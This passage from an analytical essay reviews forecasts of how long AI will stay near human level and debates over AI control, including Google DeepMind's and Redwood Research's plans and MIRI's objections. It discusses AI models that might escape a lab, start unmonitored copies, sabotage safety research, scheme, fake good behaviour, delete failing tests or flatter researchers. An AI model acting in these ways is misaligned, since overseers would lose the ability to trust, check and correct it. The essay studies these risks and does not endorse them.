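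These plans probably strongly influence how people think about the problem now, even without a theory of takeoff speed. But they don't lead everyone to the same fear. The most common concerns in the interviews were that a few people would gain too much power and that progress would speed up out of public view. Someone can be very worried about what happens inside AI companies and hardly think about an AI escaping from one. The sample is also far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many because they had published or spoken on related subjects, and 157 did not take part.

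The effect of funding is harder to assess. Open Philanthropy employed Cotra, Davidson and Karnofsky while they wrote the forecasts and scenarios in the table, and it was a major funder of safety research. Yudkowsky claims that it chose which work to fund based on its long timelines. He says staff told him that they would judge grant applications roughly by the views in Cotra's report. If he is right, Open Philanthropy delayed the change in attention.

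One LessWrong commenter replied with nearly the opposite impression, that most of the foundation's money for AI safety had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and a higher risk of misalignment than Yudkowsky described. According to the commenter, many staff believed in such scenarios, and many also thought grants could do more about them. The second motive resembles Karnofsky's reason for nearcasting, and someone could hold it without thinking an early date is likely. If the commenter is right, the foundation pushed researchers towards the near future well before ChatGPT. Neither side gave figures, and settling the disagreement would require a list of grants sorted by the scenario each was meant to address.

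### What do researchers say about their own reasons?

No one seems to have surveyed safety researchers on why they shifted their attention from sudden superintelligence to escape and sabotage, or whether a forecast influenced them. There is also little data on what they find plausible. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) states that nobody knows which safety arguments and scenarios experts find most convincing.

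The closest thing to a survey of this change is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have caused it. One was the sudden superintelligence of older writing, in which a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The other four were many AIs seeking influence and later failing disastrously, AIs pursuing goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, AI making a war worse, and deliberate misuse of AI. None of the five described an AI escaping from its developer or sabotaging research.

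Among respondents, 69% had lowered their estimate for sudden superintelligence since entering the field. Researchers were therefore moving away from that scenario almost two years before the datacentre post, and before Davidson's spreadsheet. Clarke and colleagues warn that this may not reflect a change of mind about takeoff, since respondents may have thought sudden superintelligence as plausible as ever but come to believe that some other disaster would happen first. "Other scenarios" received the highest median estimate, 20%, and most of the scenarios people described there had never appeared in public.

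The survey shows a gap that a new account could fill. Its results fit the idea that Christiano's essay weakened the old picture in 2018 and that nobody had yet found a convincing replacement. But people could also have lost confidence in the old picture because critics had attacked it for years, or because newer scenarios competed with it.

By 2026 there was some direct evidence that timelines and priorities were correlated. In the survey of safety leaders, those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards saying that people working on existential risk should spend more on the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. This pattern could arise because short timelines made people worry about misaligned AI, because worry about AI made people find short timelines believable, or because both spread through the same social circles.

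People who expected AGI sooner gave a higher chance of human extinction or permanent loss of power, but the correlation between AGI date and risk was weak (−0.25), so timelines account for only about 6% of the variation in the answers. The question about spending may also have confused people. One commenter guessed that some had answered as if the total budget were fixed, while others had voted for more of everything. The survey also measures interest in a wider category than escape and sabotage, because a takeover by misaligned AI need not begin in a lab.

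The strongest agreement was on the need for more work on people using AI to seize power, which 43 of the 59 wanted. One commenter thought the organisers had encouraged this by recommending memos on the subject before the event. An organiser replied that attendees had voted up many of those memos. If attention is moving to this risk next, forecasts can hardly be the whole explanation, because short timelines are as good a reason to fear an AI that obeys a dictator as one that escapes.

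A few people have argued about whether the length of the human-level period *should* change what they do. In the comments on *The Problem*, one person said that three years of nearly human-level AI would make a takeover look about a third as likely. Another asked whether it was better to improve the odds in that case or to work towards a pause in AI development, and doubted that anyone could model the three years with much confidence. Someone who agrees with the first commenter has a reason to study human-level AI at work in the lab, but someone who agrees with the second might accept the same forecast and spend no time on it.

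### Who uses the forecasts now?

It is much easier to show that people use the forecasts as a justification. The clearest case is a 2025 paper from the AI research lab Google DeepMind, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, in which Shah, Irpan and colleagues set out the assumptions behind their plans and what follows from each. They are highly uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. They therefore prefer precautions that developers could quickly add to today's training methods over more reliable methods that might not be ready in time.

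They also assume "approximate continuity", meaning that if computing power and research effort grow gradually, general ability should grow without large jumps. That lets the team test its methods on each generation of models and leave the new risks of superintelligence to future work. The paper is mainly about AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It is the clearest written example of forecasts leading a developer to concentrate on roughly human-level AI.

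But the team does not assume that the human-level period will be long. They write that continuity does not limit how fast AI improves in calendar time. Drawing on economic growth models of the kind Davidson used, they think it plausible that automated research could set off a runaway feedback loop and leave people very little time to react. They propose having AI do more of the safety work as well, but admit that a misaligned model could then sabotage research that people would find hard to check.

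Shah and colleagues suggest treating a model as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring, in case training fails to make it trustworthy. They call this "AI control", a name that Shlegeris and Greenblatt did much to promote. A January 2024 post arguing for control links to the datacentre post, so by 2025 the threat model was influencing later work separately from the forecasts.

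A second paper from April 2025 keeps the two even further apart. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, report the conclusions of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. The 13 authors include researchers from Redwood Research and from universities and laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, so these ideas had travelled a long way from the handful of people who commented on the datacentre post. They name two thresholds:

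- AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. The company would then lose more by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers.
- AI agents can quickly reach catastrophic abilities, for example within a year, with only a few people to help and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training.

Clymer and colleagues expect sabotage and unauthorised internal copies by the time agents automate most research. They cite Shlegeris for the copies. They cite Davidson only for the possibility that AI will rapidly improve itself, which they say may never happen, so they would still have reason to fear sabotage if Davidson were wrong. That fear does depend on automation arriving fairly soon, which they base on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. Extending the trend, they estimate that agents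 might do a full week of an engineer's work by early 2027. They also think most of the precautions would take more than two years to prepare.

Developers' own policies support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. By the spring of 2025, according to Clymer and colleagues, the safety policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI all covered AI that improves AI. But a company could adopt such a policy without believing that its own model would ever escape or work against it. Google DeepMind's policy, for example, described the danger as people misusing models that speed up AI progress, letting somebody obtain or spread other powerful systems unsafely.

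At the time, the American and British AI institutes examined models only before their public release and had no way of tracking what a company used internally. Clymer and colleagues wanted developers to tell their governments promptly about dangerous abilities in internal models too. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) finds growing attention to internal use and automated AI research on both sides of the Atlantic, and considers how far the European Union's AI Act already applies. It cites Davidson's later work on intelligence explosions. But lawmakers could have other reasons for covering internal use, such as preventing model theft or secret work on weapons, so a law that does so doesn't show that its drafters accepted any forecast of takeoff.

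Later summaries can also make the original forecasts seem closer to the present debate than they were. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses Christiano's essay to represent a "gradual" view, in which AI takes years to go from human level to far beyond it, and presents Davidson's model as a formal way to analyse the question. But Christiano had written about years between two rates of economic growth, and Davidson's best guess was that the step after AGI would take less than a year. Someone who reads only this summary could easily conclude that gradual progress had always meant a long period of human-level AI.

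The subject has meanwhile moved from internet forums into the centre of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including Davidson, the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Its title refers to the outcome in which AI passes through the human range quickly.

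## How long do forecasters now expect the human-level period to last?

Since Davidson's report, a handful of forecasters have estimated how long AI will take to go from automating an AI company's programming to superintelligence. Most of their central guesses are between one year and a few years, though several leave a real chance of ten years or more. "Many years" is at the slow end of these forecasts. It is a central guess only if the period is measured from when AI can do a good part of a researcher's work, a point that by some estimates has already passed.

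### A century of research in a year

In *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanied the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) supposed that a leading company builds a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 and asked how soon superintelligence would follow. Their median forecast was about a year. A superhuman coder can do the programming in AI research as well as the company's best engineer and thirty times faster, and the company can run thirty copies for every human researcher on 5% of its chips. People still decide which experiments are worth doing.

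Kokotajlo and Lifland split that year into three steps. For each step, they estimated how long human researchers would take without AI help or extra chips. They then divided that time by how many times faster they estimated the research would go with AI.

The first step is from the superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, which is also as good as the best human at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already have these skills. Otherwise, their median was that people would need four years to add them. They thought the coder would make research 5 times as fast and the superhuman researcher would make it 25 times as fast. At a constant speed-up of 5, four years of work would take 0.8 years, and at 25 it would take 0.16 years. The answer is in between, because the speed-up grows during the step. If it grows by the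 same percentage with each bit of progress, then

*time = (4 ÷ 5) × (1 − 1/5) ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.4 years*

The 15% chance of no gap lowers the median to about 0.3 years, or less than four months, which matches their simulation.

The four-year estimate blends several cases. If the coder lacks only practice at research, and suitable exercises need no more computation than its earlier training did, the forecasters guessed two years. If the exercises need much more computation, or if nobody knows how to teach the missing skills, they guessed about five.

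The speed-up of 5 is much smaller than the speed-up of about 100 they expected for the coding itself, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, discuss what the results mean and decide what to try next. A superhuman coder hardly speeds those things up.

The later steps need far more work. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought people would take 19 years to get from AI that matches the best human AI researchers to AI that is vastly better, and another 95 to extend that ability to every cognitive task. Over those two steps, they expected AI's speed-up of research to rise from 25-fold to 250-fold and then to 2,000-fold. Together with the earlier step, the medians add up to 118 years of human research, which AI would get through in roughly one year.

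The forecast depends heavily on AI making research hundreds of times faster, far more than anyone has measured. If the speed-up stayed at 5 times, the 118 years would take almost 24, and at 25 times they would take nearly five. The human-only estimates are also extremely uncertain. The 80% range for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years. For the whole passage from superhuman coder to superintelligence, it runs from about three months to more than 70 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment.

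### Does better judgment feed on itself?

In December 2025, the group replaced this forecast with a more detailed one, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its takeoff starts with an automated coder, which is somewhat easier to build than a superhuman coder. After that, the speed depends mainly on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Once AI writes all the code, writing it faster helps less and less because the company runs out of chips for experiments. Better taste still helps because the AI learns more from each experiment.

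Better taste could also make progress accelerate, because an AI that chooses good experiments helps build a successor that chooses better ones. But the easiest discoveries come first, so each improvement takes more effort than the last. If the first effect is stronger, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. In the new model's median case with Lifland's estimates, better taste alone makes each doubling take 1.2 times as long.

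That small change in the ratio matters a lot. If the first doubling takes three months, then ten doublings, which make research about a thousand times faster, take about ten months at a ratio of 0.7 and six and a half years at 1.2. The model's takeoffs take less than six and a half years because companies also buy more chips and get some help from better coding. The ratio is also very uncertain. Doublings speed up in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*.

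The result is slower mainly because the AI Futures Project used a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste will improve. It based this estimate on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on various measures in the past. Game-playing programs took decades to pass through that range, which points to slow progress, and *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) discusses similar data from other fields, collected by Katja Grace. The slowness is puzzling because human brains differ very little from one another compared with how much they differ from other animals' brains. This suggests that getting from an ordinary mind to a brilliant one shouldn't take much extra engineering.

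With Lifland's estimates as inputs, the model produced a 26% chance that AI would get from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance that it would take under three. In his own forecast he raised these to 30% and 60%, because the model leaves out AI's ability to speed up chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy, and because he thought companies with an enormous AI workforce could switch to kinds of research that need fewer chips.

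In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland gave a median of two years and an 80th percentile of ten years, or perhaps a bit more. He finds slow takeoffs plausible but less pressing than fast ones, because people could do something about them later. If other researchers reason like Lifland, a forecast of many years could lead them to give the human-level period less attention now.

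The AI Futures Project's 2026 updates changed its forecast dates more than the length of the human-level period. In April, the group moved its dates for AI that matches top experts earlier by about as much as its dates for automated coders, and Kokotajlo made small changes that slightly sped up the takeoff he forecasts. In August, the group began to account for a company having to train a new model before it can benefit from a better training algorithm. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely and slows the forecast somewhat. But Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, because of forthcoming tests by P-Zero Research.

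Brendan Halstead, who published his first forecast in the August update, narrowed the range at both ends. He thought AI was quite unlikely to take more than five years to get from automated coder to top-expert level, since it would help make chips as well as software. He therefore gave equal weight to capping this period at two years, five years, ten years or not at all. In a quarter of cases he also set a minimum of six months, in case the model leaves out slow steps in the real process.

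### Could a new kind of AI skip human level?

These models start from AI as companies build it now. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks superintelligence will come from a different kind of algorithm, one that will pass through the human range very fast. In 2025, he argued that human intelligence has a fairly simple core. Once an AI with that core can do anything impressive, he thinks researchers may need only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence, which a team of sixty could do in six months at most. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher run at 57 times human speed in October 2027, doing about 1.6 million person-years of research in that month alone.

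Ryan Greenblatt, who helped develop the idea of AI control, expects the new algorithm to have weaker versions too. Developers would probably combine these with language models, which would make the transition smoother. Early versions would also waste a lot of computation, so they would first become useful in huge datacentres and improve there for a while. He pointed out that language models also have a simple core. Someone could explain much of it in 30 pages, yet getting from the basic idea to today's systems took years of research.

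Greenblatt used the board game Go to estimate that strongly superhuman play takes about 30 to 300 times as much computation as skilled human play. He measured skill in standard deviations, the usual unit for how far someone is from the average. A skilled player is about two standard deviations above the median, and a program three above the best human is about 7.5 above the median. He estimated that a program like AlphaGo Zero gains two to four standard deviations for every tenfold increase in computation.

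He expects smaller gains in practice around the level of top humans, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation. If that rate held throughout, crossing the same gap would take about 40,000 times as much computation.

We can turn these ratios into rough lengths of time. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note by the researcher Thomas Kwa, assumes that software was becoming five times as efficient each year while the computing power available to AI developers grew 2.6-fold. Together, these multiply effective compute by about thirteen a year. At that rate, a factor of 30 takes about 1.3 years, a factor of 300 takes 2.2, and a factor of 40,000 takes just over four. AI that speeds up research would shorten all of these times. The calculation also assumes that the distance in Go is some guide to the distance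 in science, and nobody knows whether it is.

It does help explain how AlphaGo Zero could pass every human in three days. Greenblatt noted that one version went from about the level of the thousandth-best player to beyond the best in 25 hours of training. But progress within a single training run can look misleadingly fast, because it leaves out the long time developers need to create an algorithm that can be trained like this.

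Byrnes replied that today's language models are more like the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. In his view, they are already in the human range in many respects, and the new algorithm would be the one to surpass everyone. Greenblatt thought this comparison undermined Byrnes's view, because it implies that language models will do a large share of human work first, and that the new algorithm will then need vast computing resources and perhaps a year or two to beat the best humans. So even if Byrnes is right about the algorithm, there could be a human-level period based on language models, which would end abruptly when the new algorithm overtook people.

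Others in the discussion debated whether a partly finished version of the new algorithm would be useful. Evolution built the brain in small steps, so most of its parts must have been useful when they appeared, which suggests that an incomplete copy should be useful too. But a piece-by-piece copy of a modern steam engine may do nothing until the last piece is in place, even though the first steam engines developed gradually. Greenblatt forecasts that takeoff will last from six months to a few years, depending on what one counts, with some chance of about a decade.

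### Will AI researchers run out of chips?

A company that automates research gains millions of hours of labour but few extra chips. Kwa's note shows how much this could matter. Like Davidson, he assumes that people move to the tasks that AI can't yet do, so if AI does a share *f* of the tasks, each remaining one gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as many people. At 99% automation, that is a hundred times as many. His formula for the output of the research is

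*output = (people per remaining task)ᵅ × (computing power)ᶻ*

Each exponent measures how much research output grows when that input increases. In Kwa's ranges, the labour exponent is between about 0.1 and 0.35, so a hundred times as much labour would multiply output by only about 1.6 to 5, while a hundred times as much computing power would multiply it by about 11 to 58. If these exponents are right, a company can't get through the human-level period in a few weeks just by running more copies of its AI.

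Kwa's exponents are educated guesses, and they describe research as people do it now, when skilled labour is scarce. A company with more AI researchers than it can use would have a strong reason to look for methods that need fewer experiments, as Lifland expects. The formula also leaves out superhuman research taste, and Kwa says takeoff could be faster than his model predicts if such taste makes AI development far more efficient.

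In most simulations of Kwa's model, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 despite scarce chips, because the supply of chips keeps growing. Computing power contributes more than labour to this rise. But Kwa assumes that the chip supply will grow more slowly after 2029, and Lifland also expects companies to add chips and staff more slowly in the 2030s. If automated researchers arrive after the slowdown, they may take longer to reach superintelligence.

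In the AI Futures Model, as in Davidson's, takeoff tends to be faster if AI arrives early. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because AI that arrives late could benefit from a large compute overhang. It may also start with an algorithm that uses chips very inefficiently, so finding a better one could make it improve extremely quickly.

### Testing "many years"

The longest published estimate comes from Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an AI safety researcher. In an online discussion late in 2025, he wrote that AI will take 5 to 20 years to pass through the human range, rather than the three minutes some people once feared. He is generally optimistic, and in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, written under the name agarriga, he argues that developers are basically succeeding in making AI do what they intend.

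He expects slow progress because new models need huge investments and improve fairly slowly during training, and because progress so far has been very smooth. He thinks there may be one or two larger jumps but no continuous acceleration. METR has found that the length of the tasks AI can complete grows exponentially, but he compares this to sound, which seems only a little louder each time its pressure doubles. He thinks each new model can do much longer tasks while seeming only slightly cleverer than the last.

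Chess programs also improved gradually. Another participant noted that they gained only about 400 rating points a decade, even though computer hardware improved 100 to 1,000 times per decade from the 1960s on. But chess programs never designed their successors, and the same participant expected AI to improve noticeably faster once it was about as good at AI development as a skilled person. Someone else who agreed that progress had been steady so far expected the same. Garriga-Alonso's range depends heavily on this acceleration not happening.

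The estimates in the table don't all measure the same interval. "Top-expert AI" means AGI as the AI Futures Project defines it.

| Forecaster | Date | Start | End | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year | 3 months to over 70 years |
| Lifland, for the AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Between 1 and 3 years | 30% under 1 year, 40% over 3 |
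| Lifland, on AXRP | Early 2026 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 2 years | 20% over about 10 years |
| Lifland, on AXRP | Early 2026 | Automated coder | Top-expert AI | 1.25 years | – |
| Halstead, for the AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated coder | Top-expert AI | – | Over 5 years "quite unlikely" |
| Greenblatt | 2025 | Varies | Varies | – | 6 months to a few years, perhaps 10 |
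| Byrnes | 2025 | First impressive AI of a new kind | Superintelligence | – | 0 to 30 person-years of work |
| Kwa, at METR | February 2026 | AI does 25 to 50% of AI research | AI does 99% | About 6.5 years | Most runs end by the mid-2030s |
| Garriga-Alonso | Late 2025 | Bottom of the human range | Top of the human range | – | 5 to 20 years |

Kwa's model forecasts dates, so the 6.5 years is the time from January 2026, when he assumes AI was doing a quarter to half of the work, to his median date for 99%. He also assumes AI never does quite all of the work, so the figure leaves out the final step to superintelligence.

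Subtracting one forecast date from another can give a badly wrong estimate of the time between them. In the interview, Lifland's median was 2032 for an automated coder and 2035 for top-expert AI, but his median for the time between them was 1.25 years, not three. This can happen because both steps might take very long. Suppose that each of two steps is equally likely to take one, two or twelve years. The median for each is two years, but the median for both together is 13, because a single slow step is enough to delay the end. Subtracting the first median from the total would suggest that the second step takes 11 years. Kwa's figure doesn't have this problem, because January 2026 is a known date.

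The medians measured from an automated or superhuman coder are all three years or less. They don't support the claim that forecasters came to expect many years of human-level AI, though Lifland takes the possibility seriously.

The claim fits the forecasts better if the human-level period started earlier. If it began when AI was doing perhaps a third of AI research, it lasts at least six years in Kwa's model. Lifland's median date for superintelligence was about 2036 when he gave the interview, ten years after Kwa's starting point, although he has since moved his other dates earlier. Garriga-Alonso didn't say when his 5 to 20 years began. If they began with ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the low end of his range would be late 2027, earlier than most forecasts of superintelligence.

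### Has the period already begun?

By late 2026, AI was doing a substantial part of the work at leading AI companies, but it is hard to say how much. According to the AI Futures Project, Greenblatt has privately estimated that AI makes research labour there about 1.7 times as productive. By Kwa's formula, that would mean AI does about 41% of the tasks, which is within the range he assumed for January. Greenblatt's estimate and Kwa's range are guesses by well-informed people in the same circle, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

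Anthropic's figure for August is lower. Using its own models to make the ratings, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development. It also reported no sustained doubling in its pace of development, which is compatible with the 26% figure. If AI took over 26% of the tasks completely and people remained the bottleneck on the rest, Kwa's formula gives a speed-up in labour of only 1.35 times, and chip shortages would reduce the effect on progress. METR's estimate is higher, with Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but its range starts at 1.3 times.

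OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to work on. Well-defined tasks make up much of a junior researcher's job, but they don't include most of what makes a senior researcher valuable.

Tests of research judgment are few and seem to disagree. In July, Kirgis and colleagues reported two case studies in which AI agents worked on research questions from papers that had not yet come out. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers the agents produced. Halstead, however, cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Opus 5, an Anthropic model released the same month, matched "expert humans" in research taste. P-Zero's tests used tasks with checkable answers, and an AI could do well on those but still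 be bad at producing a paper that experts think worth publishing. The case studies also used an older model and produced only two papers.

In the interview, Lifland said that the rate at which AI's taste improves was probably the most important number for forecasting a fast takeoff, and that essentially nobody had studied it publicly. P-Zero's results changed his forecast a few months later, so further tests of this kind could still change it a good deal.

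The human-level period may have no clear beginning. *The Problem* argues that weak AIs will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and that strong ones will be well outside the human range. An AI might write code faster than any person but need someone to notice that its experiment makes no sense. Such an AI may already be human-level in the ways that matter most for escaping a lab, because starting an unmonitored copy takes programming skill and access but no scientific taste.

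Distrust could make the period longer. Halstead thinks the last obstacle to automating coding may be "epistemics and alignment", meaning whether AI reasons soundly and does what people want. A company might then have agents with the technical skill to replace its engineers, but still need engineers to check them. The agents would stay at roughly human level, with access to the company's systems, for as long as they couldn't be trusted to work unchecked.

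Governments could also lengthen the human-level period. *Plan A*, a proposal from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, would replace the race with roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development on the way to superintelligence, according to Rodriguez and Cox. The group thus treats a long human-level period mainly as something governments would have to bring about on purpose.

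## Is the human-level period where most of the danger lies?

*Plan A* proposes a decade of slower development, which is worthwhile only if what happens while AI is roughly human-level affects what happens afterwards. Hardly anyone thinks a human-level AI is as dangerous as a superintelligence. People who focus on the early period mostly do so because its AIs will help design and test their successors. If those AIs do this honestly and well, superintelligence may be fairly safe by the time it arrives. Critics doubt the work would go well, even with honest AIs and several years to do it.

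### Handing over the work

Redwood Research expects AIs to eventually become too capable for developers to contain by monitoring and restricting them. By then, the AIs have to be trustworthy. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) therefore considers letting AIs do nearly all the work of building safe successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. It recommends doing this when the AIs are only slightly more capable than the job requires. The AIs must not be scheming, which means secretly working against the people they serve, and they must be good at the job, including the parts where nobody can quickly check whether they are right.

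Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, estimated how much such AIs could get done. He imagined AIs that outperform the best human experts in AI research, safety research and philosophy, but are not wildly superhuman. They try hard to do what the company wants, even on work that nobody can easily check. He guessed that they would supply about 3 million years of labour per year, with each copy working at about 50 times human speed, and that the company would devote a fifth of them to safety:

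*3,000,000 ÷ 50 = 60,000 copies at work at any one time*

*60,000 × 1/5 = 12,000 copies working on safety*

*2 months × 50 = 100 months ≈ 8 years of work by each copy*

In two months, then, the company would get as much safety research as 12,000 top experts could do in about eight years, or roughly 100,000 person-years. Greenblatt rounds the workforce to 10,000. In six months, each copy would do 25 years of work. That many copies isn't far-fetched, since Anthropic already runs half as many agents, though much less capable ones, but Greenblatt says the uncertainty is very wide.

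The AIs would also be improving. If they became as productive as the original AIs running five times faster, another two months of their work would equal about 42 years of work by the same 12,000 experts. Greenblatt thinks that AIs that start out trustworthy would probably stay that way for at least this long, and would have done an enormous amount of safety research by then. He concludes that anyone who expects disaster from this starting point must believe either that takeoff is very fast or that alignment, making AI pursue the aims its developers intend, is very hard.

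He also allows that safety research might need more computing power than the company can spare. Copies can work on theory indefinitely, but they have to share chips for experiments. In Kwa's model of AI research, a hundred times as much labour produces only about 1.6 to 5 times as much output. If safety research is similar, two months would achieve far less than one would expect from the number of person-years.

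This argument doesn't depend on human-level AI lasting many years. Greenblatt expected only about six months to a year or more in which AIs are at least very helpful for safety work, and he still thought a good outcome was about as likely as not. He gave about a 60% chance that AIs would not scheme until some time after they had overtaken top experts at nearly everything. He gave about a 35% chance to the whole favourable story, in which the AIs are honest, there is a decent amount of time and the handover succeeds. He would be sceptical of anyone who put the risk of this approach below 3%.

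A critic in the same discussion thought Greenblatt was assuming the hardest part by starting with aligned AIs. Greenblatt replied that if they agreed about everything after that point, they had reduced most of the problem to making roughly human-level AIs trustworthy enough to take over the research. That seems right, and it would be progress because people can test such AIs repeatedly, but it doesn't show that anyone can make them trustworthy enough.

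The handover might also come late in takeoff. *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap* (2026) points out that the right moment depends on what AIs are worst at. If safety requires conceptual research that is hard to check, and AIs are comparatively bad at it, they may speed up AI development enormously before they are good enough to take over, leaving the company less calendar time. Developers could try to improve the AIs' conceptual reasoning first, but a contributor to *Diagram early handoff improve conceptual reasoning* was torn about this. It would bring AIs closer to being able to take over, and make them more likely to examine their own goals and discover that those goals differ from what people intended.

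One proposal was to have AIs imitate a thinker like Yudkowsky and do the equivalent of a thousand years of work. In *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, Yudkowsky argues that this plan fails at its first step. He asks how such a machine could do our alignment research for us if it is hard to get trustworthy work out of it. A reply in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* suggests running many slightly different imitations, which could notice and repair one another's faults. It adds that an AI planning to behave well on six-month tasks and then betray people when they asked it to build its successor might give itself away by having that thought. The reply leaves open whether this would work, but suggests that catching an AI that is faking good behavior is easier than ensuring that an AI behaves well in situations very unlike its training.

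### If the danger comes later

MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, first published *The Problem* in February 2025. It argues that AI probably won't stay at the level of the best human scientists for long, and that the threat to humanity comes from what follows. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively.

MIRI's *The Problem* rejects using unaligned AIs to align a superintelligence, and doubts that testing weaker systems will help much. You can't learn whether somebody would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching, and an AI with no real chance of taking over is in a similar position. MIRI expects that alignment could easily take several generations of researchers. Money alone wouldn't fix this, because few people can recognise a good solution and many have reasons to exaggerate the promise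 of their own. MIRI therefore wants AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem.

MIRI's estimate of several generations doesn't by itself refute Greenblatt, even though it sounds far longer than any forecast of the human-level period. AIs working at the speed Greenblatt describes could do 50 years of thinking in one year. Even a thousand years of thinking, which one participant in the discussion considered ideal for humanity, would take them 20. The disagreement is mostly about whether AIs could do this research and whether anyone could tell if they had done it properly.

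*The Problem* says that AI vastly outstrips people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. A critic replied that this seems false for many tasks, including chess and Go. One defender of the essay agreed that the sentence exaggerated, since chess programs took about 40 years to get from roughly human level to far beyond it. He suggested saying instead that people usually can't compete for more than a handful of years. He still thought the change could feel abrupt. For example, a program that recognises dogs is useless until it is accurate enough for the job, but then it is immediately faster and cheaper than a person.

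Another participant thought this small correction greatly complicated the argument for expecting an AI takeover. If AIs can do every remote job for several years before superintelligence, everyone, especially the staff of AI companies, will know that AI is a huge deal. Researchers can find out when AIs turn against people, try to fix it, and use the AIs they have to guard against stronger ones.

One participant estimated that three years of this would make takeover about a third as likely, which would still leave a chance of about 30% starting from MIRI's figure. The defender of the essay who doubted that anyone could model those years thought the hopeful stories about them were wild. He expected the stories to fail for related reasons, so having many of them didn't add much hope. Someone else objected that the essay should discuss the three years even if they changed nothing, since many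 thoughtful readers disagree with MIRI on this point.

Yudkowsky answered that even if progress is gradual, people still have to get something right the first time. Suppose a city is raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn it down. People can learn a lot from the baby dragon, but they still have to apply those lessons correctly to an adult they have never met, whether it grows up in a day or a decade. Or suppose two dozen things change between an AI that can't defeat humanity and one that can. Careful researchers might see early signs of twelve and anticipate another six, but the remaining six would surprise them.

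Shlegeris replied that to predict failure in a new situation, one has to say which differences from the old one matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He agreed that it would be foolish to trust an AI with power just because it had behaved well without any. Yudkowsky answered that current methods are already failing, as when a model deletes the tests its code doesn't pass, and that nobody has halted development in response. Shlegeris said he had been asking whether the dragon argument was sound, not whether companies would stop. He thought a method for stopping AIs from cheating would probably keep working for the next tenfold increase in effective compute if it had already worked through many small improvements, up to AIs that could replace AI researchers.

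Yudkowsky responds by asking whether people will be careful, rather than what would happen if they were. Both questions matter, but a long human-level period is good evidence only that people would have the chance to be careful.

### Wrong answers without a plot

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks most of the danger comes from systems stronger than early AIs. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he argues that early AIs will mostly produce "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong, and so will fail to make the stronger systems safe. He considers 2 to 20% a sensible range for the chance that an early AI schemes successfully, but thinks concentrating on that risk misses the more likely problem.

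In his typical scenario, a company asks its early AI how to align a superintelligence and receives a convincing answer that doesn't work. The safety team has only worked on much weaker AIs, so it doesn't notice the flaw. The team can't build a superintelligence to test the answer without risking everyone's life. The company adopts the answer and lets the AI improve itself, and nobody finds the mistake until it is too late.

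The AI might also flatter the researchers by finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas. If they ask it to criticise its own proposal, it may give reasons that satisfy them, because that is easier than solving the problem. Even if they correctly establish that the AI isn't scheming, its answer could still be wrong. Wentworth compares this to AI-generated pictures of baby peacocks with tiny fanned-out tails, which real chicks don't have. Someone who has never seen a baby peacock can't easily tell that the pictures are wrong, and the researchers won't have a superintelligence to compare their safety research with.

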